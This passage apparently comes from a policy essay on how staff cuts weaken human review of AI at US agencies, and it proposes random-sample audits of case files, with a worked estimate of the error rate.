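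Staff cuts make this gap more serious. Will (2026) reported that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called human review of AI "untenable" because of cuts. One official's remark can't show how many reviews staff skip, but an inventory wouldn't reveal the problem either, because an agency can truthfully report that its procedure includes a human check even if nobody has time to do it properly.

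Auditors could measure directly how often staff break a rule without reading many files. If they drew 100 cases at random from one agency and found that staff had broken the rule in ten, they could put the true rate between about 5% and 18%. Repeating this at the 24 largest American agencies would mean reading 2,400 files. Getting access would be harder, because the agency holds the files and decides who may open them unless a law gives an auditor that right.
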